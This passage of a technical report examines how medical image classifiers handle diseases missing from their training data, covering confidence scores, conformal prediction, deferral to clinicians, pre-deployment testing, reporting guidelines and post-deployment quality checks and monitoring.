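Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. The scores included ensembles, distances between features and a second network trained to predict the first one's mistakes. None consistently beat plain softmax confidence, and the researchers found the same with two other network designs.

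Softmax confidence caught some errors, with an AUROC above 0.75 for separating right answers from wrong ones on every collection. But with the threshold set to defer 20% of the correct answers, it missed a large share of the errors on most collections. These tests covered only conditions in the training data, which should be easier to handle than unfamiliar ones.

The same paper uses a simulation to show why better calibration does not help find errors. In one model, confidence equals the chance of being right. A second model gives the same answers but squeezes its confidence into 90% to 100%. The second is badly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.45 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.02 for the first. Yet both have an AUROC of 0.82 for finding errors, because squeezing the scores does not change their order.

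Calibration matters for Chow's rule because the rule compares the model's confidence with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the second model would never abstain. A developer can avoid this by using labelled cases to choose the threshold, instead of assuming that the model's confidence equals its probability of being correct.

Bungert and colleagues tested nine scores on images that differed from the training data. The table gives the average error over the whole curve for three of their four tasks.

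| Test images | Softmax confidence | Best of the nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, same sources as in training | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Skin lesions, other hospitals | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Skin lesions, types withheld from training | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Lung nodules, same kinds as in training | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| Lung nodules, kinds withheld from training | 12.1% | 11.5% |
| Chest X-rays, same sources as in training | 15.3% | 14.4% |
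| Chest X-rays, other sources | 23.1% | 22.1% |

The skin lesions withheld from training were two groups of keratoses. The classifier only had to label each lesion benign or malignant, so it could have been correct even on a type it wasn't trained on. But averaged over all levels of coverage, about half of the predictions it kept were wrong. The benign keratoses had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data.

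The scoring method that did best on one test was often not the best on another. One method beat the other eight when the test images came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, but fell behind when they came from a hospital in Barcelona. A hospital therefore cannot assume that the method that worked best elsewhere will work best on its own images. Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the nine methods could reliably prevent confident errors.

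More recent studies report similar problems. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) examines models that combine several types of patient data. These models often gave correct predictions low confidence and wrong ones high confidence, particularly for conditions with few training examples, and the usual summary measures could hide this. *AdURA-Net* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model trained to abstain on ambiguous images. Its confident answers were right 95.3% of the time, but it identified only 46.8% of the uncertain cases.

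### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one as often as the developer chooses. A common version has four steps.

1. Collect n labelled images that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one the score s = 1 − (confidence in the correct diagnosis). A high score means that the classifier gave the right answer little weight.
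3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k as the threshold τ, where

   k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

   and α is the share of misses the developer will accept, such as 5%.
4. For a new image, put every diagnosis with 1 − confidence ≤ τ in the set.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th score is 0.90, the set contains every diagnosis with a confidence of at least 10%. The typical haemangioma gets 93.6% for haemangioma, 4.7% for mole and 1.7% for melanoma, so its set contains only "haemangioma". Another lesion might get 55% for mole, 38% for melanoma and 7% for haemangioma, so its set would be "mole or melanoma". A simple policy is to answer when the set has one diagnosis and defer when it has more.

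The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same mix of patients as the 99 calibration cases. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although a poor classifier will produce large sets.

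The guarantee does not extend to unseen diseases, which can never appear in the set. If one patient in ten has an unseen condition, sets that include the correct diagnosis for 95% of the others will do so for only about 86% of all patients. Deferring larger sets doesn't solve this. A Merkel cell carcinoma with the same confidence values as the haemangioma gets a set with one diagnosis, so the result looks certain and the case isn't deferred.

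Rare conditions on the list are also poorly protected, because the 95% is an average over all patients. If a disease makes up 2% of cases and the sets always miss it, the overall figure can still reach 95% as long as the sets include the correct diagnosis for 97% of the other patients. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each disease, but the formula then requires at least 19 calibration cases of each. With fewer, k is larger than n, and every set has to include the disease. The average rare condition in Google's data had only about 16 cases in total.

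### Many images from the same patient

Developers can also use the conformal formula to set the threshold of an OOD detector. He, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *PathoSafe* for a cheap microscope that checks blood cells for malaria parasites in places with no specialist. They calculated the unfamiliarity scores of familiar cells and chose a threshold that about 95% of such cells should pass. This limits how often the device abstains needlessly, but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images it will catch.

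In a test by He and colleagues, the detector flagged 5.7% of 4,134 familiar cells. It flagged 92.6% of cells from another site with a different malaria species, and 84.3% of images of parasite eggs. The researchers present the last two figures as measurements on those collections, not guarantees.

Even the guarantee for familiar cells has a weakness. The researchers had about 3,600 calibration cells, but these came from only 30 patient slides. Cells on one slide share the same stain and lighting, so a second cell from a slide adds less information than a cell from a new one. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases that n cells are worth with the formula

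effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the average number of cells per slide and ρ measures how similar cells on one slide are, from 0 (no more alike than cells from different slides) to 1 (identical). Here m is 120. If ρ were 0.1, the 3,600 cells would be worth about 280 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 30.

He and colleagues measured the effect on a related guarantee, an upper limit on the classifier's error rate for images they had degraded and then repaired with software. The limit was supposed to hold 95% of the time. They divided the slides in 200 different ways and checked how often it held.

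| What the calculation counts as one case | Upper limit on the error rate | Divisions in which the limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 5.4% | 40 of 200 |
| Slide | 25.2% | 200 of 200 |

Basing the limit on slides instead of cells changed the practical conclusion. The error rate on degraded images was 23.9% without the repair software, so the cell-based limit of 5.4% appeared to prove that the software helped. The slide-based limit was too high to prove this. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 38 slides to do so, eight more than they had.

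The abstention threshold was affected much less. On average, the intended 95% of familiar cells passed it, and in most divisions the share was between 93% and 97%. The share fell below 95% in 98 of the 200 divisions, about as many as we should expect when the average is on target. The threshold was reasonably reliable here, but all 200 divisions reused the same few slides, so we can't tell from them how reliable it would be on slides from a new clinic.

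The same problem can arise wherever one patient contributes many images, such as several photographs of one mole or hundreds of frames from one endoscopy. The developer should then count patients instead of images.

### Deferral in endoscopy

Some triage software already passes uncertain cases to people. Bernhardt and colleagues cite a 2022 breast screening study by Leibig and colleagues, in which the AI handles only the cases it classifies with high confidence. Whether such a system is safe depends on its errors in the cases no one reviews.

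Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, measured this with images from inside the digestive tract. An ensemble of five networks estimated the probability p that an image showed disease, such as a polyp or an inflamed bowel. The researchers ranked the images by entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 50% and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. At 90% it is 0.47, and at 99% it is 0.08. The software defers the images with the highest entropy.

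When the training and test images were drawn at random from the same pool, the ensemble correctly classified 96.6% of all test images and 100% of the quarter it was most confident about. The team then trained it on 837 images of one size in pixels and tested it on 5,909 images of other sizes. The two groups may also have differed in equipment, image processing or body part shown.

| Images of other sizes | All images answered | Most confident 25% answered |
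|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |

(The paper also gives the sensitivity for all images as 41.7%.)

Deferral improved every figure, but a clinic could hardly use the result. Doctors would have to review about 4,430 of the 5,909 images. Among the other 1,480 or so, the software would miss 39% of those showing disease. The published figures imply that this is about 200 images, and that about 18 of every 100 images the software confidently called normal would show disease. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' claim that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases" therefore seems too generous.

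The images the software deferred were often difficult for people too. Average entropy was highest for the mildest grades of ulcerative colitis, on which experts often disagree, and much lower for polyps. So entropy partly measured how ambiguous an image was between "normal" and "diseased". An unseen disease might not look ambiguous in this way, and the experiment did not test one. Some of the errors may also have had little to do with the change in image size, because the training set was so small.

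### Deferral in chest radiography

Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues also used entropy in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025). Their network gave a separate probability for each of four findings, and they used labelled X-rays to choose the entropy thresholds. The table gives four of their 12 results, with AUROC calculated only on the cases the software kept.

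| Collection and finding | Share deferred | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion (fluid around the lung) | 3.0% | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| PadChest, cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 15.5% | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| NIH, consolidation | 43.0% | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| NIH, effusion | 45.7% | 0.809 | 0.786 |

In four of the 12 results, including the last two in the table, AUROC fell after deferral. At worst, radiologists would have had to review almost half the cases while the software became less reliable on the rest. Aperstein and colleagues attribute the drop on the NIH collection to its differences from the other data.

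A revised version, described in ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms (R3)* (2026), decides separately for each finding whether to abstain and gives better results. With 30% of NIH cases deferred, balanced accuracy on the rest rose by 0.04 to 0.09 for all four findings. The gains also appeared in the two other collections and when the team left one collection out of training. Yesil's *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (2026) reports gains of 0.07 to 0.09 in the journal version.

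However, entropy is a poor safeguard against unseen diseases in this kind of software. An X-ray that matches none of the findings can get a probability close to zero for each. At 0.25%, the entropy is only 0.025, so the software ranks the image among its most certain cases. Instead of declining to answer, it would report that the patient has none of the findings. To catch such a patient, the software needs a separate OOD score, or a clinician has to read every image regardless of its entropy.

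### When deferral helps the patient

Penalties like Google's treat a deferred case as settled, but the clinician can also be wrong. If the clinician has a probability h of being right about a case and the review costs r, the software should defer when

1 − p > (1 − h) + r

In the brain scan study, the software withheld 18 answers, six of which were right. If radiologists got 15 of those 18 scans right, the total number of errors would fall from 34 to 25. If they got only six right, the total would stay at 34. The deferred cases are likely to be harder than average, so a clinician's usual accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on these cases.

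If a classifier has to name a disease, it cannot be right about a condition it was not trained on. It should therefore decline to answer in such cases if clinicians recognise the condition even occasionally and their review doesn't take too much time or money. The clinician may also do better if the software hides its label, because wrong labels in the reader studies described earlier often swayed people who would otherwise have been right.

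### Workload and delay

In the tests described here, the brain scan software deferred 1.8% of cases and the endoscopy software deferred 75%. In a service with 1,000 cases a week, those rates would mean 18 and 750 reviews. The deferral rate is also hard to predict. Aperstein and colleagues set thresholds with a procedure that limits deferrals to 25% by default, but the actual rate for effusion was 3% in one collection and 46% in another. A hospital that plans staffing around the developer's figure may end up with many times the expected number of reviews.

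Too many deferrals also delay diagnosis. Suppose clinicians can review 100 deferred cases a week and the software sends them 150. After ten weeks, 500 patients are waiting, and a new patient waits five weeks. A patient with an aggressive cancer could be worse off waiting than if the software had mislabelled it as a common cancer and the clinic had removed it promptly. Each abstention does more harm as the queue grows, so under Chow's rule the software should abstain less often. The clinic could instead hire more reviewers, or review the cases most likely to be dangerous first. It can also keep some cases out of the queue by checking image quality while the patient is still there to be photographed again.

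Delay matters most where specialists are scarce. He and colleagues designed their detector for health posts where the only way to get a second opinion is to refer the sample to an expert elsewhere. The detector evaluates one cell at a time, and at a false alarm rate of 5.7% it would flag about seven of the 120 cells on an average slide even if all of them were familiar. Health posts therefore also need a rule for how many flagged cells justify a referral, which the study does not provide.

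### Unequal abstention

A classifier may abstain more often for some patients than for others. Aperstein and colleagues suggest that it abstains more often on rare findings because the network has seen fewer examples of them, but their results do not clearly support this. Effusion, one of the two more common findings, had the highest deferral rate in all three collections. The pattern that Lopez and colleagues found may be more dangerous, because a model that is confident in its wrong answers about uncommon conditions will defer too few of the patients who most need a review.

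A classifier could also defer more often for some groups of patients than for others. One trained mostly on light skin may classify photographs of dark skin as unfamiliar, even when they show a common disease. Suppose it defers for 10% of 900 patients with light skin and 40% of 100 patients with dark skin. The overall rate is 13%, which looks acceptable, but patients with dark skin are four times as likely to wait. This may still be better for them than getting unreliable answers immediately, if the reviews are prompt and the reviewers are good at diagnosing disease on dark skin.

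Raising the threshold for the second group until the rates match would shorten their wait, but it would also give them more wrong answers. Training on more images of dark skin would address the cause. Either way, developers have to measure needless abstention separately for each group, which requires enough patients in each. Google's final test included only 28 cases of common conditions in people from the two darkest skin-type groups, so one case would change the measured rate by almost four percentage points.

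## What tests before deployment would reveal the problem?

A closed-set classifier will mislabel any disease it was not trained to recognize. Testing it on images of such diseases is necessary to show which wrong labels those patients get, how confident the classifier is in those labels, and how many of the cases an OOD detector catches. Ordinary test sets usually leave these diseases out.

### Why a high AUROC can hide the failure

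Developers usually set aside a random part of their images before training and test the classifier on it afterwards. This held-out set shows whether the classifier has learned to generalise or has only memorised its training images. But developers normally choose the list of diseases before they split the images, so a disease they left out is missing from both parts. The classifier can then have an AUROC of 0.95 on the held-out set and still fail on every disease left out, because the set contains no images of those diseases.

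Adding a realistic number of cases of unseen diseases would barely change the AUROC. In the earlier example, 100 melanomas and 900 harmless lesions formed 90,000 pairs, and the melanoma had the higher score in 81,000 of them, for an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose the test also includes two Merkel cell carcinomas, and the classifier gives both a lower cancer score than every harmless lesion. That adds 1,800 pairs, all ranked wrongly, so the AUROC falls to 81,000 / 91,800, or 0.88. Most readers would still call that a good result, even though the classifier did as badly as possible on the new disease.

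### Defining the patients and the exclusions

The first step is to list which patients the software is for, which diseases it can name, and which other conditions clinics are likely to send anyway. A test may exclude only patients whom a clinic could also exclude before using the software, such as children when the program is meant for adults. A test that excludes patients with Merkel cell carcinoma is unrealistic, because the clinic would not yet know their diagnosis and so could not exclude them.

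Even careful studies can exclude difficult cases. Combalia and colleagues designed the 2019 skin imaging challenge to include unfamiliar diseases, but left out borderline lesions, which are hard to classify as either moles or melanomas. Many harmless lesions had never been biopsied, and some of these were labeled by unanimous agreement among at least three experts. Requiring agreement makes the labels more trustworthy, but may also remove lesions that experts find confusing. A developer could keep such cases and report the results on them separately.

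### Consecutive cases from other hospitals

The second step is to collect images of every eligible patient who arrives during a set period at hospitals that supplied no training data. When someone picks cases from an archive instead, they tend to choose clear images of typical disease. Young and colleagues note that skin classifiers do significantly worse on images from a new institution than on images from the institution that supplied their training data.

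Consecutive cases also show how often each condition occurs, including conditions not on the classifier's list. But the developer needs a final diagnosis for every patient, and clinics usually biopsy only suspicious lesions. Patients whose lesions looked harmless therefore need months of follow-up, or the test may count a missed cancer as a correct "benign" result.

### Withholding whole diseases

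Consecutive cases will include few examples of any one rare disease. Developers can create more by treating a disease they have plenty of images of as if it were unknown:

1. Choose a disease and remove every patient who has it from the training data, including patients filed under "other" or under a second disease.
2. Train the classifier and the OOD detector from the beginning on the remaining patients.
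3. Set the detector's threshold without using the removed disease.
4. Test on the removed patients and on patients with familiar diseases from the same hospitals and machines.
5. Put the disease back and repeat with another.

If the developer starts from a foundation model, its pretraining data may have included images of the disease. In that case, the disease is not unseen, and the test may be too easy.

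A test that leaves a disease out of training measures how well the method copes with a missing disease. It does not test the network that the developer will sell, which trains on all the diseases it is meant to recognize. Testing that network requires diseases it has never trained on. Diseases with too few cases to form their own class are ideal for this. They are also useful in training, so a developer can use some of them for training and others for testing, as Google's dermatology team did.

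The choice of diseases matters as much as the number of images. A test of false reassurance needs dangerous diseases that resemble harmless ones on the classifier's list, but the unfamiliar category in the skin imaging challenge contained no cancers. The test also needs several diseases. Even if a detector works well on all ten diseases that a developer withholds, it could still fail on up to about 26% of the diseases it will meet (the 95% upper limit). That figure assumes the ten are a random sample of those diseases, which they are not, because a developer can only withhold diseases that were common enough to be in the collection.

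### Guidelines for testing the detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) give a procedure for choosing an OOD detector for a particular medical dataset. They used tables of intensive care records from Amsterdam, but most of the procedure also applies to images. They recommend testing the detector on three groups of patients who should differ from those in the training data.

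| Group | Examples from the guidelines | A possible equivalent for skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Patients outside fixed criteria | Excluded ages | Children, if the software is for adults |
| Patients outside criteria that can change | Patients on a ventilator | Lesions that a doctor has already treated |
| Patients with a new or underrepresented disease | COVID-19 | Merkel cell carcinoma |

If the developer has enough records of excluded patients, the existing detector can score them. If not, the developer withholds one group at a time from the training data and trains a new detector each time.

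The Amsterdam team compared six detectors. In one test, the familiar group was patients on their last day in intensive care. Patients further from discharge are less like that group, so a good detector should distinguish them from it more easily, and five of the six did. The test is useful because it does not depend on a single threshold or disease.

They also tested the detectors on 130 patients with COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The best detector, a density model called a normalizing flow, had an AUROC above 0.90, and three others were above 0.70. But the flow also scored above 0.90 on 140 patients with only suspected COVID-19. Some of them presumably did not have it, so the detector may have been responding to something both groups shared, such as severe breathing problems or the way a separate database had recorded their data. Adding a comparison group of similar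 patients without the new disease would help to determine whether a detector is responding to the disease itself.

Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that a detector can mistakenly flag a listed disease because the training data contain few examples of it. They advise developers to monitor the scores of such diseases. But if a diagnostic classifier has seen too few cases to recognise the disease reliably, passing the patient to a clinician may be the right decision. The developer should report how often the detector flags each listed disease and how often the classifier identifies it correctly.

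The guidelines also recommend that doctors review the patients with the highest unfamiliarity scores and the measurements that produced those scores. With images, this might reveal images of the wrong body part in the "familiar" set, or show that the detector responds mainly to a ruler in the image.

The team recommends density models over scores based on a classifier's confidence, and one such model, the flow, was among its two most consistent detectors. But the team suspects that density models fail more often on images than on tabular data, so a developer of imaging software should copy the tests but not the choice of detector. The team also leaves open how to combine several test results into one decision. An average could hide a failure on a dangerous disease, so it seems safer to publish every result and give the worst ones the most weight.

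### Wrong and degraded images

The next step is to add images that should never have reached the classifier, such as the hand X-rays and side views that Cao and colleagues describe for a chest X-ray program. The results for these images should stay separate from those for unseen diseases, because a detector that flags every hand X-ray can still miss every new disease.

Developers can also damage good images in steps, for example by adding blur. The unfamiliarity score should rise with the damage, and the software should flag the image before its label becomes unreliable. If the label changes before the software flags the image, the threshold is too high.

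Simple changes to an image are also worth testing. Young and colleagues propose that a classifier for clinical use should distinguish diseases well in the intended population, have high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, and produce stable predictions when the same lesion is photographed differently. Their networks met only the first of these criteria. Averaging predictions over several altered copies of each image is an obvious remedy for instability, but it did not improve the AUROC of their main network.

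Tests need to measure accuracy on images with artefacts separately for each disease. In the skin imaging challenge, hair, pen marks and ulceration reduced accuracy in ways that depended on the diagnosis. A classifier might do well on pen-marked lesions overall because most of those in the test are moles, but still misclassify marked melanomas.

### Results by subtype

A test report should list every diagnosis, with the number of patients, the labels the classifier gave them and the share that the detector flagged. Instead of a single figure for skin cancer, such as 95% sensitivity, it would have separate rows for melanoma with pigment, melanoma without pigment, Merkel cell carcinoma and so on. A row with three patients proves very little, but readers can at least see how few patients with that diagnosis were tested.

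The test report should also include images that the software could not process. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients in a test have unusable images, and the software is right about 90% of the others. It then gives a correct answer for 828 patients, or 82.8% of the total. If patients with rare diseases are more likely to have their images rejected, leaving out those images also makes the software look better at rare diseases than it is.

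### Silent trials

The last step before clinical use is a silent trial, in which the software analyses patients' images as they arrive but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot affect care. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials for measuring how well a model performs when conditions differ naturally from those in its training.

*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model meant to identify infants whose kidneys were swollen because of an obstruction. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the side of the obstructed kidney were distributed differently than before, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent trial datasets.

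A silent trial could find those problems because they affected many patients at once. None of them was a new disease, and a silent trial is much less likely to find a failure on one rare disease. A trial of 5,000 patients has a 61% chance of including no case of a disease that affects one in 10,000 patients.

A silent trial can measure how common unlisted diseases are as a group, which a developer needs to know to set the abstention threshold. If 100 of 5,000 patients in the trial turn out to have an unlisted condition, the true share at that clinic is probably between 1.6% and 2.4%. Staff can also look up what label the software would have given each of the 100 and whether it would have flagged them.

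A silent trial, in which clinicians do not see the software's labels, depends on the clinicians' own diagnoses being right. If the software and the clinician both mistake a carcinoma for a haemangioma, the label counts as correct until the patient returns and the error is found. The trial also cannot show how clinicians would respond to a wrong label.

### How many patients would a test need?

If a disease affects one in 10,000 of the patients who would use the software, a test on 300,000 consecutive patients would include 30 cases on average. The chance of getting at least 30 would be only about 50%, and a developer who wants to be 95% sure needs roughly 395,000 patients. A clinic that sees 20,000 patients a year would take 15 years to supply 300,000.

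Thirty cases are also not many. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of missing none of n patients is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A perfect result on 30 test cases is still reasonably compatible with a miss rate of up to 9.5%, at which the chance of a perfect result is 5%. A quick approximation for n cases is 3/n, which gives 10% here.

| Cases, none missed | True miss rate could be as high as | Patients needed at 1 in 10,000 |
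|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 600,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3,000,000 |

A single miss among the 30 would raise the upper limit to about 15%. These figures count patients, not images.

Testing rare diseases as a group is much more feasible than testing each one separately. If 200 diseases each affect one patient in 10,000, together they affect 2%, so 1,500 consecutive patients at a clinic would include about 30 with one of them. The result would show how well the software handles the clinic's rare diseases on average, but not how well it handles Merkel cell carcinoma, because the sample might include only one patient with it or none.

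### Ways to get more rare cases

An enriched test set adds rare cases from archives to a set of ordinary patients. This is the cheapest way to estimate how many cases of a disease the software detects. But archived cases have a confirmed diagnosis, so they may be larger, more advanced or more typical than cases are when a clinic first sees them, and the estimate may be too high.

Enrichment also inflates the share of flags that are correct, because that share depends on how common the disease is. The earlier hypothetical detector catches 80% of unseen cases and wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones. In a test set with 30 rare cases and 970 other patients, 11% of its flags would be correct. In a clinic where one patient in 10,000 has the disease, about one flag in 2,500 would be correct. Developers can correct for this if they know how common the disease is.

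Hospitals can instead pool real rare cases in a shared collection, so that 30 hospitals with one patient each have 30 cases to test on. But if the rare cases come mostly from specialist centres, a detector may respond to the centre's camera instead of the disease, as in some of the benchmarks described earlier. Each hospital should therefore submit some common cases from the same machine as its rare ones. Making the collection public creates another problem, because later models may be trained on it.

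Synthetic images, which a generative model produces, are the weakest evidence, although they seem the easiest option. A generator trained on images from 16 patients with a disease can produce 1,000 more, but these may all be variations on the original 16 cases. If the software misses none of the 1,000, carelessly counting each image as an independent case gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the miss rate, while counting the 16 patients gives 17%. The generator may also leave faint traces in its images, and a detector that picks up on those traces would seem to recognise the disease. A generator also cannot show what a disease looks like without examples or a good description.

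The pooled collection with matched common cases seems the best of these options for measuring missed diseases. Enriched sets are a reasonable substitute when the rare and common cases come from the same hospital. Synthetic changes are more useful for testing blur and artefacts, because the developer knows exactly what changed and can compare against the original image.

### What the reporting guidelines require

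Journals and researchers use checklists to check that published studies include the information readers need. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026) notes that these checklists serve different purposes and are not interchangeable.

STARD-AI is the reporting guideline for AI studies of diagnostic accuracy, which include most of the tests described here. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, so most studies in this field were finished without it. According to a 2021 protocol for the guideline, much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms was published without any AI-specific reporting standard.

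Four other reporting guidelines were available earlier. CLAIM covers medical imaging studies, and *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* lists many of the criteria in CLAIM's 2024 revision. TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate a diagnosis or a future outcome (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*). DECIDE-AI covers the first small studies in live clinical use. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*).

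| Guideline | Excluded cases | Unusable images | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Handling of missing data | Includes robustness and uncertainty |
| TRIPOD+AI | Eligibility criteria and reasons for omitting data | How users should handle poor or missing inputs | Performance in key subgroups, but no item on failure analysis |
| DECIDE-AI | Criteria for patients and for data | Handling of missing or low-quality data | Significant errors, with their rate, causes and effects on care |
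| CONSORT-AI | Criteria for patients and for data | How researchers assessed and handled poor data | Results of any error analysis, or the reason for not doing one |

CONSORT-AI's separate criteria for data are useful because a patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan that the software cannot use, and readers need to know how many such patients there were. At the consensus meeting, only 77% of the experts voted for the first wording of the item on poor-quality data, short of the 80% required for inclusion, but 97% accepted a revised version.

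TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI have no item on how the software behaves with diseases absent from its training data, so a study can follow any of them fully without testing one such disease. CONSORT-AI's item on error analysis comes closest, because the analysis might reveal that several errors involved these diseases. But a trial without an error analysis also complies if its report justifies the omission.

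That is partly because these are guidelines for reporting, not for designing a study. Collins and colleagues state that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality. An extra item on which conditions the test left out, and what the software does when it encounters one, would show readers the gap, though it would not force anyone to test those conditions.

### How often do developers report such tests?

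In 2021, Young and colleagues wrote that few published skin classifiers had been tested on types of lesion missing from their training data, and that approved AI tools were already in use without any reported tests like theirs. Combalia and colleagues searched the literature on melanoma diagnosis up to February 2021 and found 30 relevant studies. Some had tested algorithms on unfamiliar diseases, but none had systematically examined which errors the algorithms made on those diseases.

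Reviews that score studies against CLAIM provide broader but less direct evidence. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* examined 138 articles on brain tumours from 2018 to 2021, which met an average of 20 of the 42 CLAIM criteria. It identified validation as one of the areas that needed improvement.

Reporting may have improved since then without the tests improving as much. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis* (2026), a review of software that looks for disease around dental implants on X-rays, found that studies met 73% of the CLAIM reporting criteria on average. Yet none tested its software on external data, only one justified its sample size, and few reported robustness or uncertainty. These reviews do not count tests on diseases withheld from training, but a study that used only its own hospital's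 images is unlikely to have included one.

Products on the market also vary in how far their developers have tested them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) lists the best published evidence for programs that analyse images of the eye. LumineticsCore, a program for diabetic eye disease, had a randomised trial. For SELENA+ and Medios AI, the best evidence was a silent study of new patients, and for at least four other products it was a study of stored images. The review found no published evidence for DeepDee.

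## What can catch unfamiliar cases after deployment, and what do regulators require?

Once a hospital is using a classifier, it can check each image before the classifier labels it and watch for changes across thousands of images. Image checks can stop a hand X-ray or a badly blurred photograph, and monitoring can reveal that a new scanner has changed the pictures. Neither is likely to catch a single patient who has a good image but a disease missing from the training data. Device law makes manufacturers responsible for the safety of products in use, but none of the binding US, EU and UK rules described here requires OOD detection by name.

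### Checks on each image

Hospitals store X-rays in the standard DICOM format, which includes a header recording details such as the body part and the view. The simplest check reads the header and rejects images of the wrong kind. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that headers are a poor basis for this. In their data from 39 centres in seven countries, one header field gave the view for only 56.5% of 22,274 X-rays. Where the field did give the view, relying on it would have labelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of cases.

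The team's software, AutoQC, examines the image itself. It identifies the view, removes lettering, crops empty borders and scores the quality. The quality score caught only 34.0% of poor images and wrongly rejected 3.3% of good ones. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays were poor, it would reject about 17 of those and 31 good ones.

Most of the misses occurred because the score did not respond to scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the collections. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, the score caught every remaining poor image, including blurred and low-contrast ones. A quality check can therefore catch every fault its designers expected and still miss others, much as a classifier fails on diseases it was not trained to recognize.

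A check can also rely on a shortcut. One network that the team trained to recognise frontal views became less accurate when they erased the lettering from the X-rays, so it had partly relied on that lettering. But in 0.47% of images, the erasing software misidentified jewellery or metal on clothing as lettering and painted over part of the lungs, which could hide a lesion in live use.

Selby and colleagues built AutoQC to help developers clean image collections before training and have not yet tested it as a safeguard in patient care. AutoQC took about 17 seconds per image with 100 processors and a graphics card, which is acceptable for preparing a dataset but may be too demanding for a small hospital.

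### Photographs that are too poor to grade

Eye screening programmes have to decide what to do with photographs that nobody can interpret. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used a Californian collection of 186,266 retinal photographs. Human graders had judged 91% of them of at least adequate quality, so software that agreed with the graders would reject the other 9%.

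The share of patients affected could be higher than the share of photographs rejected. If the software needs one usable photograph of each eye, the share of patients who fail the check is probably between 9% and 17%. The lower figure assumes that poor photographs always come in pairs from the same patients, and the higher one that the two eyes fail independently. Staff can often take another photograph straight away, but some patients will need a second visit or an appointment with an eye specialist, and those who do not come back will not be screened.

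A stricter check on image quality would reject many more patients for little benefit. Koch and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It correctly decided whether patients needed a referral for 96% of excellent photographs and 92% of adequate ones, but its sensitivity was almost the same for both, at 67% and 66%. Accepting only excellent photographs would have excluded 40% of the usable ones.

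Quality checks occasionally catch, by accident, a disease that the classifier has no category for. A cataract clouds the lens and can blur the photograph, so the software rejects the image and a clinician may then find the cataract, but most diseases do not spoil the image. In Koch's data, about 10% of the photographs that passed the quality check came from patients with other eye conditions, such as glaucoma, for which the network had no category. Among patients who did not need referral, the network referred about 4% of those with such conditions, compared with 2% of those without them.

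A sharp, well-lit photograph of a Merkel cell carcinoma should also pass every check on modality, view and quality, because it shows the right part of the body in the right way. Only a check for unfamiliar features of the lesion itself could stop it.

### How monitoring detects a change

Monitoring compares groups of images instead of judging each one. The most successful of the three methods that Koch and colleagues tested trains a second network as a detective:

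1. Take a sample of the images used to validate the classifier and a sample of recent images from the hospital.
2. Train a network to tell the two groups apart, using only part of each sample.
3. Test it on the rest. If it does better than chance, the two groups differ in some way.

The method is practical because it doesn't require the recent patients to be diagnosed first. The table shows how often it detected four simulated changes after training on 1,000 images from each group. The researchers set the false alarm rate at about 5%, so a detection rate near 5% means the test failed to detect the change.

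| Change in the recent images | 30 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients with other eye conditions | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Only photographs of merely adequate quality | 29% | 81% | 100% |
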